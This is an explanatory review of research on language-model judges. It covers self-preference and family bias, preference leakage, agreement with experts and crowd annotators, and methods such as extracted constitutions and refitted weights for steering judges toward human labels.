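A judge could favour its own style without recognising it, because the text is easy to predict. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has at each step of a text, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the six judges they tested favoured responses with low perplexity, and that four did so more strongly than people did. After they accounted for perplexity, whether the judge had written the response made little difference for four of the six. They couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so their results don't directly explain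 its bias of 0.52.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to model families. Judges from four families compared responses from all four, but never judged their own outputs. The study measured family preference by comparing the support that one family's responses received from different judges. The last column below uses the same data to show how much more often each judge supported its own family than the others, which mostly reflects which family writes the best responses.

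| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Same-family lift | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift, although the obvious measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased. The average lift was 6.7 points. It didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for the choices of two human annotators on 248 pairs, so it probably doesn't just reflect a difference in quality. However, the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they saw.

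The average lift may also be an underestimate. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge changed its choice when the responses swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted these as ties, which hides any preference for the judge's own family. Among the consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points, but this subset is not representative because it includes far more verdicts from Qwen than from Gemma.

Same-family responses had a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for responses from other families. Adding this difference in predictability to the regression reduced the effect of belonging to the same family by 61%. This fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it, because something else could make a response easier to predict and also make the judge prefer it. A direct test would change a response's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

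### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from a different family if that model learned from the judge's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned "student" models on responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the same three models judge the students against each other.

The leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that student gets from the two judges, as a percentage of that average. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges, but in 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher, so the score for GPT-4o's student is 20%. The full score is the average of the two students' scores.

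| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training data | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's outputs wrote it | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote it | 8.9% |
| A model from an older series of the family judged | 2.8% |
| The student learned from the judge's preference labels through DPO | 5.2% |
| The student only saw four example responses in its prompt | −2.7% |

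These figures all come from one pairing, GPT-4o with Gemini. The score for GPT-4o with Llama was close to zero, so leakage doesn't occur in every pairing. The DPO result is the most relevant to RLAIF, where the judge supplies labels instead of responses. It suggests that imitating a judge's writing creates a much stronger bias than learning from its choices. But many developers do both, fine-tuning a policy on model-written responses before preference training.

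The judges recognised their students' responses with only 30% to 53% accuracy, about what guessing would give. Yet a small classifier could tell which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the students had clearly picked up distinctive habits. When another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic habits, leakage for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting habits instead lowered it to 9.8%. These results support familiar style as the explanation more than recognition.

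Li, Sun and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-4's verdicts on pairs that people had labelled. Before any correction, GPT-4 wrongly favoured its related student 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favoured the other model. Instructions in the prompt and paraphrasing didn't reduce this gap, and having GPT-4 reason before its verdict only lowered it to 15.6. Calibrating the verdicts with a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3.

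### Machine-written and human-written text

Judges' preference for familiar text may extend to machine-written text in general. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In another experiment, the models chose between papers based on human-written or machine-written abstracts. Research assistants faced the same choices without knowing whether a person or a model had written each text. The table excludes cases where an assistant had no preference.

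| Text written by | GPT-4 chose the machine-written version | Research assistants chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, product advertisements | 87% to 88% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5, product advertisements | 55% to 62% | 34% |
| GPT-4, paper abstracts | 77% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5, paper abstracts | 60% | 53% |

The gap is very large for advertisements but modest for abstracts, where the machine-written versions may simply have been better. The models are also old, and the human sample was a small group of research assistants, who aren't typical shoppers.

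Mixtral 8x22B, a model from a different company, chose GPT-4's advertisements over human-written ones in 95% to 96% of cases, more often than GPT-4 did, so self-preference doesn't fully explain the result. Using a judge from another family might therefore remove a bias towards one company's models but keep a bias against human writers.

### Panels of judges

The usual remedy for family bias is to combine judges from several families. If only one of four judges shares a candidate's family, averaging their verdicts would reduce a 6.7-point lift to about 1.7. With a balanced panel, candidates from the judges' families also get roughly the same lift, though a candidate from a fifth family gets none.

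Awuni and colleagues measured how often outcomes changed when they varied a balanced panel of four judges. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of outcomes, and removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4%. Using Qwen alone changed 22.1% and using Gemma alone changed 58.3%, but Gemma mostly chose based on the order of the responses, so its figure is weak evidence of family bias.

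These numbers show that a panel's verdicts depend on its members, but they don't show that the balanced panel is right. The balanced panel matched the human consensus on 57.1% of pairs, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common human label. The study doesn't report whether single judges did worse on the same pairs.

Combining judges into a panel also doesn't remove biases they all share, according to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). In that study, judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. A panel would also keep any shared preference for machine-written text. The high agreement between GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini suggests that a panel of these three would still differ from people in many of the ways its members do.

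A stricter alternative is to exclude every judge related to a candidate model, but this requires knowing which models wrote the candidate's training data. Developers know this about their own models, but someone ranking other companies' models usually doesn't.

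## Agreement of judges with experts and with crowd annotators

A judge that agrees with people on 70% of pairs could be excellent or mediocre, depending on who the people are and how often they agree with each other. That rate of human agreement varies with the task, the annotators and the treatment of ties. Researchers often treat it as a ceiling on how well a judge can be expected to match people, but judges sometimes exceed it.

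### Raw agreement, kappa and ties

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. Some of this agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for that, usually by estimating chance agreement from how often each annotator gives each label.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is fairly high, as *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes. If a judge and a person compare a strong model with a weak one, and each picks the strong model's response in 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each had picked the two models equally often, the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76.

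Ties complicate both measures. If a person calls 30 of 100 pairs a tie and the judge never does, they can't agree on more than 70. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, eight judges agreed on 73% of overall choices, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.47. Differences in how often the judges declared ties affected both numbers.

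Researchers can drop every pair that either annotator called a tie, but this removes many close comparisons. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, reports that any two of three judges agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons with ties included and on 82% to 91% with ties excluded.

### How a judge can exceed the human ceiling

Suppose each pair has one response that most people prefer, and each person picks it with probability $p$, independently of everyone else. Two people agree if they both pick it or both pick the other one, which happens with probability

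$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If each person independently has a 70% chance of picking the more popular response in a pair, two people agree on 58% of pairs. A judge that always picks the more popular response agrees with each person on 70%. Its agreement with people is higher than their agreement with each other, even if its judgment is no better than theirs, because its labels don't contain the individual variation that makes people disagree.

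*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports nearly the same numbers for automatically produced research reports. Two experts agreed with each other on 58% of pairs, while the judge agreed with an individual expert on 68%. However, the study used only ten pairs, and the confidence interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%, so its advantage could be due to chance.

Comparing a judge with a majority vote makes the judge look even better. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge of written arguments matched the majority of human participants 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. But an individual also matches the majority more often than they match another individual, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Solving the formula above for 56% gives a $p$ of about 67%, so the judge's lead over a typical person is closer to 5 points than to 16.

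The same study also includes a fairer test, which leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge agree with the rest. The judge did at least as well as the person 84.1% of the time.

A judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other can still be a poor substitute for them in training. If 70% of people prefer one kind of response, a Bradley–Terry model trained on their labels gives it a reward about 0.85 points higher than the alternative. If a judge picked it every time, training would widen that gap as far as it could, and the reward model would not reflect the 30% of people who wanted something else. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) attributes most disagreements in two human-labelled datasets to unclear requests and differing tastes in style, so the minority's choices aren't just noise.

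A judge can agree poorly with people even when the people agree closely with each other. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from a tiny GPT-2 model. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.967, perhaps because many of the answers were obviously bad. Two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340. Judges can also be consistent without agreeing with people. These two gave exactly the same score on all three attempts for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers.

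### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

The common claim that judges agree with people over 80% of the time comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare six models' answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, each with a follow-up. They also took about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person and how often two people agreed with each other.

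| Votes | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first question, with ties | 66% | 63% |
| MT-Bench, first question, without ties | 85% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up, with ties | 66% | 67% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up, without ties | 85% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena, with ties | 64% | – |
| Chatbot Arena, without ties | 87% | – |

GPT-4's agreement with people exceeds 80% only when ties are excluded. Ties include cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the answers swapped places. Excluding all ties removes about 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person on the first question. Random labels would match 33% of the time with ties and 50% without, but correcting for chance still leaves a gap: GPT-4's kappa would be about 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without.

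Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. On the Arena votes, Claude agreed with people 53% of the time when ties were counted, 11 points below GPT-4. Without ties, its agreement rose to 84%, only 3 points below GPT-4's, because more than half of the comparisons were excluded.

Agreement also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and MT-Bench included models as far apart as LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. This helps explain why newer judges often get lower scores. The three judges tested by Wedgwood and colleagues agreed with people on 68.0% to 70.5% of pairs, and the 21 judges tested by Cao and colleagues matched the labels of 17 datasets 66.5% of the time on average. The pairs in these tests are different and probably harder, so the lower figures don't mean that judges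 have got worse since 2023.

Zheng and colleagues also showed people GPT-4's verdict when it differed from their own. People considered the verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have pointed out things they had missed or just been persuasive, but either way, people's first choices aren't a fixed standard.

Human agreement rates don't transfer well to other tasks. *MindTailor* uses 63% and 81% as reference points for judging emotional support, although these figures come from graduate students comparing answers to questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and writing. A useful ceiling for a judge's agreement with humans has to come from the same kind of annotators labelling the same kind of pairs.

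### Experts and crowd workers in MultiPref

The graduate students in MT-Bench were experts only in a loose sense. The definition in MultiPref is stricter, since its experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. They also report that about 26% of all MultiPref labels are ties. MultiPref's creators used it to study which pairs of responses to send to people and which to a model.

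Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts who labelled each pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Disagreement within each group does not fully explain the difference between experts and crowd workers. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the groups still gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These are probably the easier pairs, so the true rates could be higher.

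Jha then had three open-weight judges from 2026 label a sample of 2,500 pairs. The first three columns of numbers below cover the pairs where the judge's verdict didn't reverse when the responses swapped places. The last column covers the whole sample.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers | Difference | Difference, whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 2.6 points |
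| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 | 2.2 |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts. This fits the results for GPT-4-Turbo, whose preferences for length and formatting in MultiPref were also closer to the non-experts'. But the evidence is fairly weak, because two of the three differences aren't statistically distinguishable from zero in the full sample.

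The scoring also partly explains the low rates of agreement. Each group has two annotators per pair, so when they disagree there is no majority and a rule has to decide the label. This happens for about half of the expert pairs. If experts split or declared ties more often than crowd workers, a judge that rarely declares a tie would match the crowd more often even if it didn't favor the crowd's taste. Comparing the judges with both groups on only the 2,885 unanimous pairs would test this.

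Jha considered noise in the judges' labels as an explanation for the difference but withdrew it, because the judge most sensitive to response order leaned most towards the crowd. The difference might also arise because developers trained these models on labels from crowd workers, but this is untested.

Technical choices can matter more than the 3-to-7-point difference between experts and crowd workers. When Jha changed only the output format, from a structured object to a single digit, the judge's verdict stayed the same on just 47.2% of 500 pairs.

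Switching from expert to crowd labels left the ranking of the six models in MultiPref unchanged. Jha estimates that the same switch would move at least one model in 86% of ten-model rankings and in nearly all 20-model rankings. Jha also conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement between experts and crowd annotators on individual pairs, although the random part would mostly average out in training.

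### Dietitians and psychologists

The gap between experts and other people could be larger when it takes training to notice mistakes. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to 25 questions in their field. The language-model judge was GPT-4.

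| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

All four percentages for GPT-4 are multiples of 4, as expected if the researchers compared it with one combined expert label per question. If so, the expert persona improved agreement by one question in each field. The persona also lowered agreement from 70% to 40% on which mental health answer was clearer, though on only about ten questions.

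If GPT-4's figures do measure agreement with a combined label, GPT-4 did worse than the table suggests. When two dietitians agree 75% of the time, the formula above implies that a typical dietitian could match the group's preferred answer up to 85% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4.

The experts' explanations help account for the gap. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed problems like this. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that too much information could overwhelm a client.

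Ten people without specialist training then compared the same answers in each field, and GPT-4 agreed with them about 80% of the time. That suggests GPT-4 judged health advice more like a layperson than a professional. But with 25 questions, the difference between 64% and 80% is only four questions, and all the models involved are now old.

Newer judges might do better, if only because they are more consistent. *Ideation Arena* (2026) compares judges with scientists on research ideas. When the ideas swapped places, GPT-4o gave the same overall verdict only 45.0% of the time, while ten other judges did so 70.6% to 92.5% of the time. A judge whose verdicts often change with the order of the ideas can't match anyone's very well, though consistency alone doesn't show that a judge shares the scientists' preferences. In law, there is still reason for caution, because a model's marks on the exam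 for Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from the examiners'.

Models are sometimes closer to experts than to crowd workers. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) compared text classifications by GPT-4, a computer scientist and crowd workers with a biology expert's labels. GPT-4 matched 83.6% of the expert's labels and the computer scientist matched 85.9%, but the majority vote of crowd workers matched only 47.7%. Combining 20 crowd labels per item still didn't raise agreement above GPT-4's, which shows that adding annotators doesn't make a crowd as reliable as an expert. The task had defined categories, so the result is weak evidence about preferences.

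A doctorate doesn't make someone an expert on every question in their field. In one part of *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), computer scientists sorted questions into those within, near and outside their expertise. In another, experts evaluated answers to questions they had written themselves. Medical and legal studies could use the same design to test whether a judge agrees less with professionals when the professionals know more about the question.

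### A user-experience study with newer judges

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for more recent judges. The system it describes simulates customers on bank and fashion retail websites, then recommends improvements. Three PhD students with experience in engineering teams decided whether each of 43 recommendations was useful, and the researchers compared GPT-5.4's decisions with the students' majority decisions.

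GPT-5.4 was too generous at first, accepting 43% of the recommendations that the students had rejected, and its kappa was 0.40. Adding one sentence to its prompt to encourage conservative judgements raised kappa to 0.48. The later GPT-5.5 reached 0.591. The students' average kappa with each other was 0.724, so Chowdhury and colleagues describe the two judges as reaching 67% and 82% of the human ceiling.

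That ceiling was measured after the students had discussed their disagreements and changed nine labels. When they worked independently, their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.38. The judges took no part in the discussion, so the independent figure is arguably the fairer comparison, and by that standard even the original GPT-5.4 did about as well as a person. But the judges had the advantage of being compared with the students' majority label. The best test would be to measure how well each student's original labels matched the final majority.

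The improvements are also small in absolute terms. If useful and useless recommendations were about equally common, kappas of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.591 correspond to roughly 30, 32 and 34 matching decisions out of 43. The researchers wrote the extra sentence in response to errors on these recommendations, so new recommendations would better test whether it helps.

### Reddit votes on legal and academic advice

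Agreement was lowest on the Reddit forums for legal advice and for academics, where GPT-5.1 matched the votes on about 30% of pairs. Wedgwood and colleagues used 10,418 pairs, so chance can't explain a rate this far below 50%.

The pairs come from the Stanford Human Preferences datasets, whose preference labels are based on Reddit votes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that a comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than another comment on the same post despite being written later. Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so this rule prevents a comment from being labeled as preferred just because it was posted earlier.

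The score still measures popularity with the forum's readers, who may vote for a joke or for a comment that shares their anger at a landlord, and who don't need to know any law. Votes are therefore a poor guide to the quality of legal advice. But random or irrelevant votes would pull agreement towards 50%, not below it. Agreement would fall to 30% only if voters consistently liked what GPT-5.1 dislikes. The apparent difference in taste over length and formality on the academic forum would fit this explanation.

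A simpler explanation would be that the labels were accidentally reversed. On the dataset's Hugging Face page, a label of 1 means that comment A is preferred. In Wedgwood and colleagues' formulas, a label of 1 means that response 1 beats response 0, and one of their prompts presents response 0 as text A. If they loaded comment A as response 0 and left the labels unchanged, every label would be backwards. A true agreement rate of 70%, which GPT-5.1 scored on their other data, would then appear as 30%.

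Some findings also look odd as reported. Detailed, specific legal advice that goes beyond telling someone to contact the police has a win-rate difference about 16 points lower for Reddit users than for GPT-5.1, although people presumably visit the forum for that kind of advice. If the labels are reversed, the academics actually prefer longer and more formal comments, as people do in MultiPref.

This evidence is circumstantial, and Wedgwood and colleagues may have converted the labels correctly. They could check quickly, because the original data includes both comments' scores, and the comment labelled as preferred should have the higher score. Until someone does, the 30% figure isn't good evidence that GPT-5.1 and Reddit users have opposite tastes in legal or academic advice.

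## Steering judges towards human labels with extracted principles

A developer who finds that a model judge disagrees with people can rewrite its prompt, but first needs to know what people want. Inverse Constitutional AI extracts a short list of principles describing these preferences from a small sample of human labels. A judge then receives the list with each new pair of responses.

Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval's human-labelled pairs, using the majority vote of the four annotators as the label. They drew 65 pairs at random and had GPT-4o propose, test and filter principles that explained the labels. They then prompted a judge with the resulting constitution and counted how often the judge matched the labels on 65 other pairs. They repeated the process six times, and each run cost about $2.20.

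The constitutions made almost no difference to how often the models matched people's actual labels. GPT-4o matched them slightly less often with a constitution than with a standard prompt, and GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly more often. GPT-4o had little room to improve because it already agreed with these annotators on most pairs. Its agreement may have dropped because it concentrated on a few written principles and overlooked subtler differences between the responses.

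The researchers tested whether principles could change a judge's choices at all by reversing every label, so that the correct choice was always the response people had rejected. The last column below shows what GPT-4o would score without principles if its verdicts were inverted, assuming it always picked a response.

| Pairs for extraction / testing | GPT-4o with a standard prompt | GPT-4o with extracted principles | Standard verdicts, inverted |
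|---|---|---|---|
| 65 / 65 | 27% | 66% | 73% |
| 324 / 324 | 34% | 61% | 66% |

### What the reversed labels show

Principles extracted from 65 labels were enough to make GPT-4o choose against its usual preferences on unseen pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same principles, did no better than chance. Claude models followed one of these sets of principles better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, but less well than GPT-4o. So the method needs a judge capable enough to follow principles that conflict with its usual preferences.

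But reversing every label is a crude change, and inverting the standard verdicts would have worked better than the extracted principles in both tests. Developers usually want a much smaller correction, such as stopping a judge from rewarding padding without changing its other preferences. The experiment provides little evidence about whether extracted principles can do that.

Findeis and colleagues also extracted constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users and for two groups of PRISM annotators. Each constitution improved agreement with the user or group it came from, but generally didn't transfer well to the other user or group. However, they tested these constitutions on the same pairs they had extracted them from, and one of the users had labelled only nine pairs.

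A better test used 100 labels from each of two parts of HH-RLHF. Crowd workers had chosen the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful response in the other. With constitutions extracted from these labels, GPT-4o-mini matched more of the human labels on 1,000 new pairs from each part than it did with a standard prompt. The harmlessness constitutions all included an instruction to avoid promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness ones often mentioned tone and engaging the user. Some of the improvement may come from telling the judge which of the two tasks it was doing, so a handwritten instruction to choose the less harmful response might have done nearly as well.

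### Conflicts between principles

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) identify a more basic obstacle. Principles often favour different responses, and a list of principles provides no way to resolve these conflicts. Two of the researchers behind Inverse Constitutional AI also worked on this paper.

Suppose a constitution for the bread question has three principles. The invented percentages show how often each principle matched the labels in the sample.

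| Principle | Matched the labels | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more concise response | 70% | A |
| Choose the response with practical advice | 60% | B |
| Choose the response with clearer formatting | 58% | B |

Three methods can all follow the constitution and still lead to different choices. A majority vote of the principles picks B, a rule that follows the most accurate principle picks A, and a model judge that reads the whole list could pick either. The judge might give no weight to practical advice because the user only asked for an explanation.

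Clifford and colleagues measured how much the labels depend on the method, using six models and response pairs from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Each constitution had 30 principles. On new pairs, the model judge and the majority vote picked the same response 73.4% of the time, compared with about 53% if their errors had been unrelated. The constitution therefore constrains the choice, but more than a quarter of the labels still depend on the method.

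The model judge matched 64.5% of the human labels, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues argue that the judge fills gaps in the list of principles with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy doesn't come from the list. This is plausible because many of the principles hardly ever applied. Half of those GPT-4o-mini extracted from Chatbot Arena applied to fewer than 1% of the training pairs, and one it extracted from PRISM favoured responses that avoid "mentioning previous recipe failures". However, the comparison doesn't include a judge without principles, so it can't show how much the principles helped.

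The majority vote may also look worse than it should. The researchers selected the 30 principles that gave the vote its best results on the training pairs. It matched 69.5% of labels there, but much of that advantage disappeared on new pairs. When they instead selected principles by the number of correct minus incorrect predictions, the vote came within 1.4 points of the judge.

Writing an explicit rule for every conflict isn't an easy solution either. A decision tree does this by checking one principle at a time and branching on the result, but it matched only 58.0% of the labels. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd, which means at least 16,384 endpoints for 29 principles. A tree short enough to read has to base each decision on only a few principles.

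### How well a constitution transfers between models

Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72% or 73% of the time (the paper gives both figures). When the same model answered twice, its answers matched 80.5% of the time.

Much of the disagreement between models is therefore noise. If each model had a fixed reading of every principle but random errors reversed 11% of its answers, it would agree with itself about 80% of the time. Two such models whose readings matched in 86% of cases would agree 72% of the time.

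Agreement also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-nano agreed with each of the other five only 65% to 67% of the time. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with each other 78% to 80% of the time, close to the 80.5% average for a model's agreement with itself. A constitution may transfer reasonably well between capable models but poorly to a small, cheap one, which a developer might want to use to label a large dataset. The comparison with self-agreement is only rough, because the more capable models may agree with themselves more often than the average.

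Models can also extract different principles from the same labels. DeepSeek's constitution for PRISM rewarded understanding the user's concern and paying attention to relationships. GPT-4o-mini's constitution rewarded inviting the user to elaborate and included advice on managing cash flow. Judges using these constitutions matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the test labels, respectively. A developer who read only one constitution could easily misunderstand what the annotators wanted.

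### Refining the principles

Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles with a procedure they call ICAI+. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labelled pairs. Candidates are dropped early if they rarely apply or, in most of the experiments, if they match fewer than 55% of the labels where they apply. If a principle matches between 55% and 65%, a model rewrites it after reading some pairs where it succeeded and some where it failed. The process continues until there are 50 principles, from which the researchers again select 30.

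Many of the refined principles include an exception. One principle favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity", which avoids a possible conflict with a principle about conciseness. The table shows how often each method matched the human labels on new pairs.

| Method of applying the principles | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge reads the full list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
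| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The model judge improved by only one point, well within the uncertainty of about two points on each figure. The majority vote improved by almost four points, and its agreement with the judge rose to 78.4%. Better principles probably helped the judge less because it had already been compensating for poor ones.

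Refinement may help most by making the majority vote a reasonable alternative to the judge. With a vote, a developer can see exactly which principles decided each label, and accuracy is only about a point lower. But refinement did little to improve transfer between models. Agreement on which response a principle favoured stayed at about 73%, and agreement on whether it applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%, perhaps because exceptions make a principle harder to apply.

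### Refitting the weights

Cao and colleagues settle conflicts with numerical weights instead. They keep a judge's answers about which response has more of each of 87 attributes, but discard its overall choice. They then fit a logistic regression to a dataset's labels to estimate each attribute's weight. In the bread example, weights of 0.5 for conciseness, 0.3 for practical advice and 0.1 for formatting would give response A an advantage of 0.1, or about a 52% chance of being preferred.

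The researchers fitted separate weights for each judge and each of 17 datasets, using three-quarters of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, average agreement with the datasets' labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

Only nine of the datasets have labels from people, though. Two have AI preferences and six have benchmark answers. The average for the nine human-labelled datasets rises by a similar amount, from 62.3% to 67.0%, but results vary widely between datasets.

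| Dataset | Source of labels | Before | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Benchmark | 65.1% | 94.4% |
| MT-Bench | People | 62.1% | 78.5% |
| Nectar | AI | 64.5% | 75.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| JudgeBench | Benchmark | 73.2% | 70.9% |

The result for RM-Bench is less impressive than it looks, because a regression could do very well just by learning to pick the shorter response. In the pairs Cao and colleagues used, the correct response was always plain and the incorrect one elaborate, so the longer response was correct only 3.8% of the time. Without RM-Bench, the average gain falls from 5.5 points to 4.0.

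Some of the remaining gain may have nothing to do with preferences. Qwen3.5-4B originally matched only 33.7% of the labels on a dataset of summaries, far worse than guessing, probably because ties and unreadable verdicts counted as errors when no test label was a tie. The regression always picks a winner, so it would gain simply by avoiding ties. Counting ties as errors might also explain why several strong judges originally matched only 51% to 57% of the MT-Bench labels, whereas GPT-4 had matched 85% of untied votes in 2023.

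On JudgeBench, where one response is correct and the other is wrong, refitting made many of the strongest judges worse. Kimi-K3's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. When it made an overall choice, it could draw on its own solution to the problem, and a weighted sum of 87 comparisons seems to lose some of that information. Refitting therefore looks more useful for matters of taste than for questions with a correct answer.

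### Fine-tuning and rubrics

An alternative to extracting principles is to fine-tune the judge on the labels. Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches on four judges, using 256 labels per dataset and then the full training sets of roughly 2,100 labels each. The table shows agreement with the reference labels.

| Judge | Unchanged | Refitted, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | Refitted, all labels | Fine-tuned, all labels |
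|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 70.2% | 64.8% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

Refitting outperformed fine-tuning for all four judges only when labels were scarce. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four, so the abstract's claim that refitting outperforms fine-tuning is too broad. Fine-tuning can change which qualities a judge detects as well as how it weighs them, but it probably needs more data to do so.

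Refitting also takes 174 calls for each new pair instead of one, because the judge has to answer 87 questions in both orders. A version with only the six most heavily weighted attributes takes 12 calls and keeps most of the gain. For Qwen3.5-27B, it reached 73.3%, compared with 74.3% for the full version.

The six attributes can also go into the judge's prompt as a written rubric, much like a constitution. This raised agreement with human labels by 1.2 to 3.0 points across all four judges. Refitting the weights of the same six attributes beat the rubric by 1.8 to 2.8 points on three judges, and the two methods nearly tied on Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B was the most accurate judge before any changes, so a strong judge may be able to balance a few written criteria without fitted weights.

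A rubric can also improve a judge's choices without giving it the intended priorities. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric raised agreement by 3.0 points, but the weights that best described its choices became less similar to the target weights.

### Inheriting people's blind spots

These methods all treat the human labels as correct, so a steered judge can learn people's mistakes along with their preferences. When people care about accuracy but overlook many errors, their labels make accuracy seem less important to them than it is. Even a judge that notices every error would learn from those labels to give errors less weight.

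Extracted principles can carry biases in the same way. Findeis and colleagues searched roughly 13,000 human labels for suspicious patterns. They found that a principle favouring "overly lengthy" responses matched 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. One favouring numbered lists matched 73% in AlpacaEval and 72% in PRISM. A principle favouring a definitive stance without nuance matched 57% in Chatbot Arena but only 49% in PRISM. This last result is less certain because GPT-4o-mini, which applied the principles, recognised confident statements poorly in a later check.

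In his thesis, Findeis notes that AI annotators inherit many human limitations and have problems of their own, such as self-preference and position bias. A constitution extracted from human labels wouldn't necessarily correct those problems, so a judge steered by one could have both the human limitations and its own biases.

A constitution has the advantage that a developer can read and edit it. Findeis and colleagues suggest deleting an unwanted principle and labelling new pairs with the edited list. They also suggest using the unwanted principle to find the pairs that support it, then removing some of those pairs or adding others that contradict it. They leave detailed tests of both ideas to future work.

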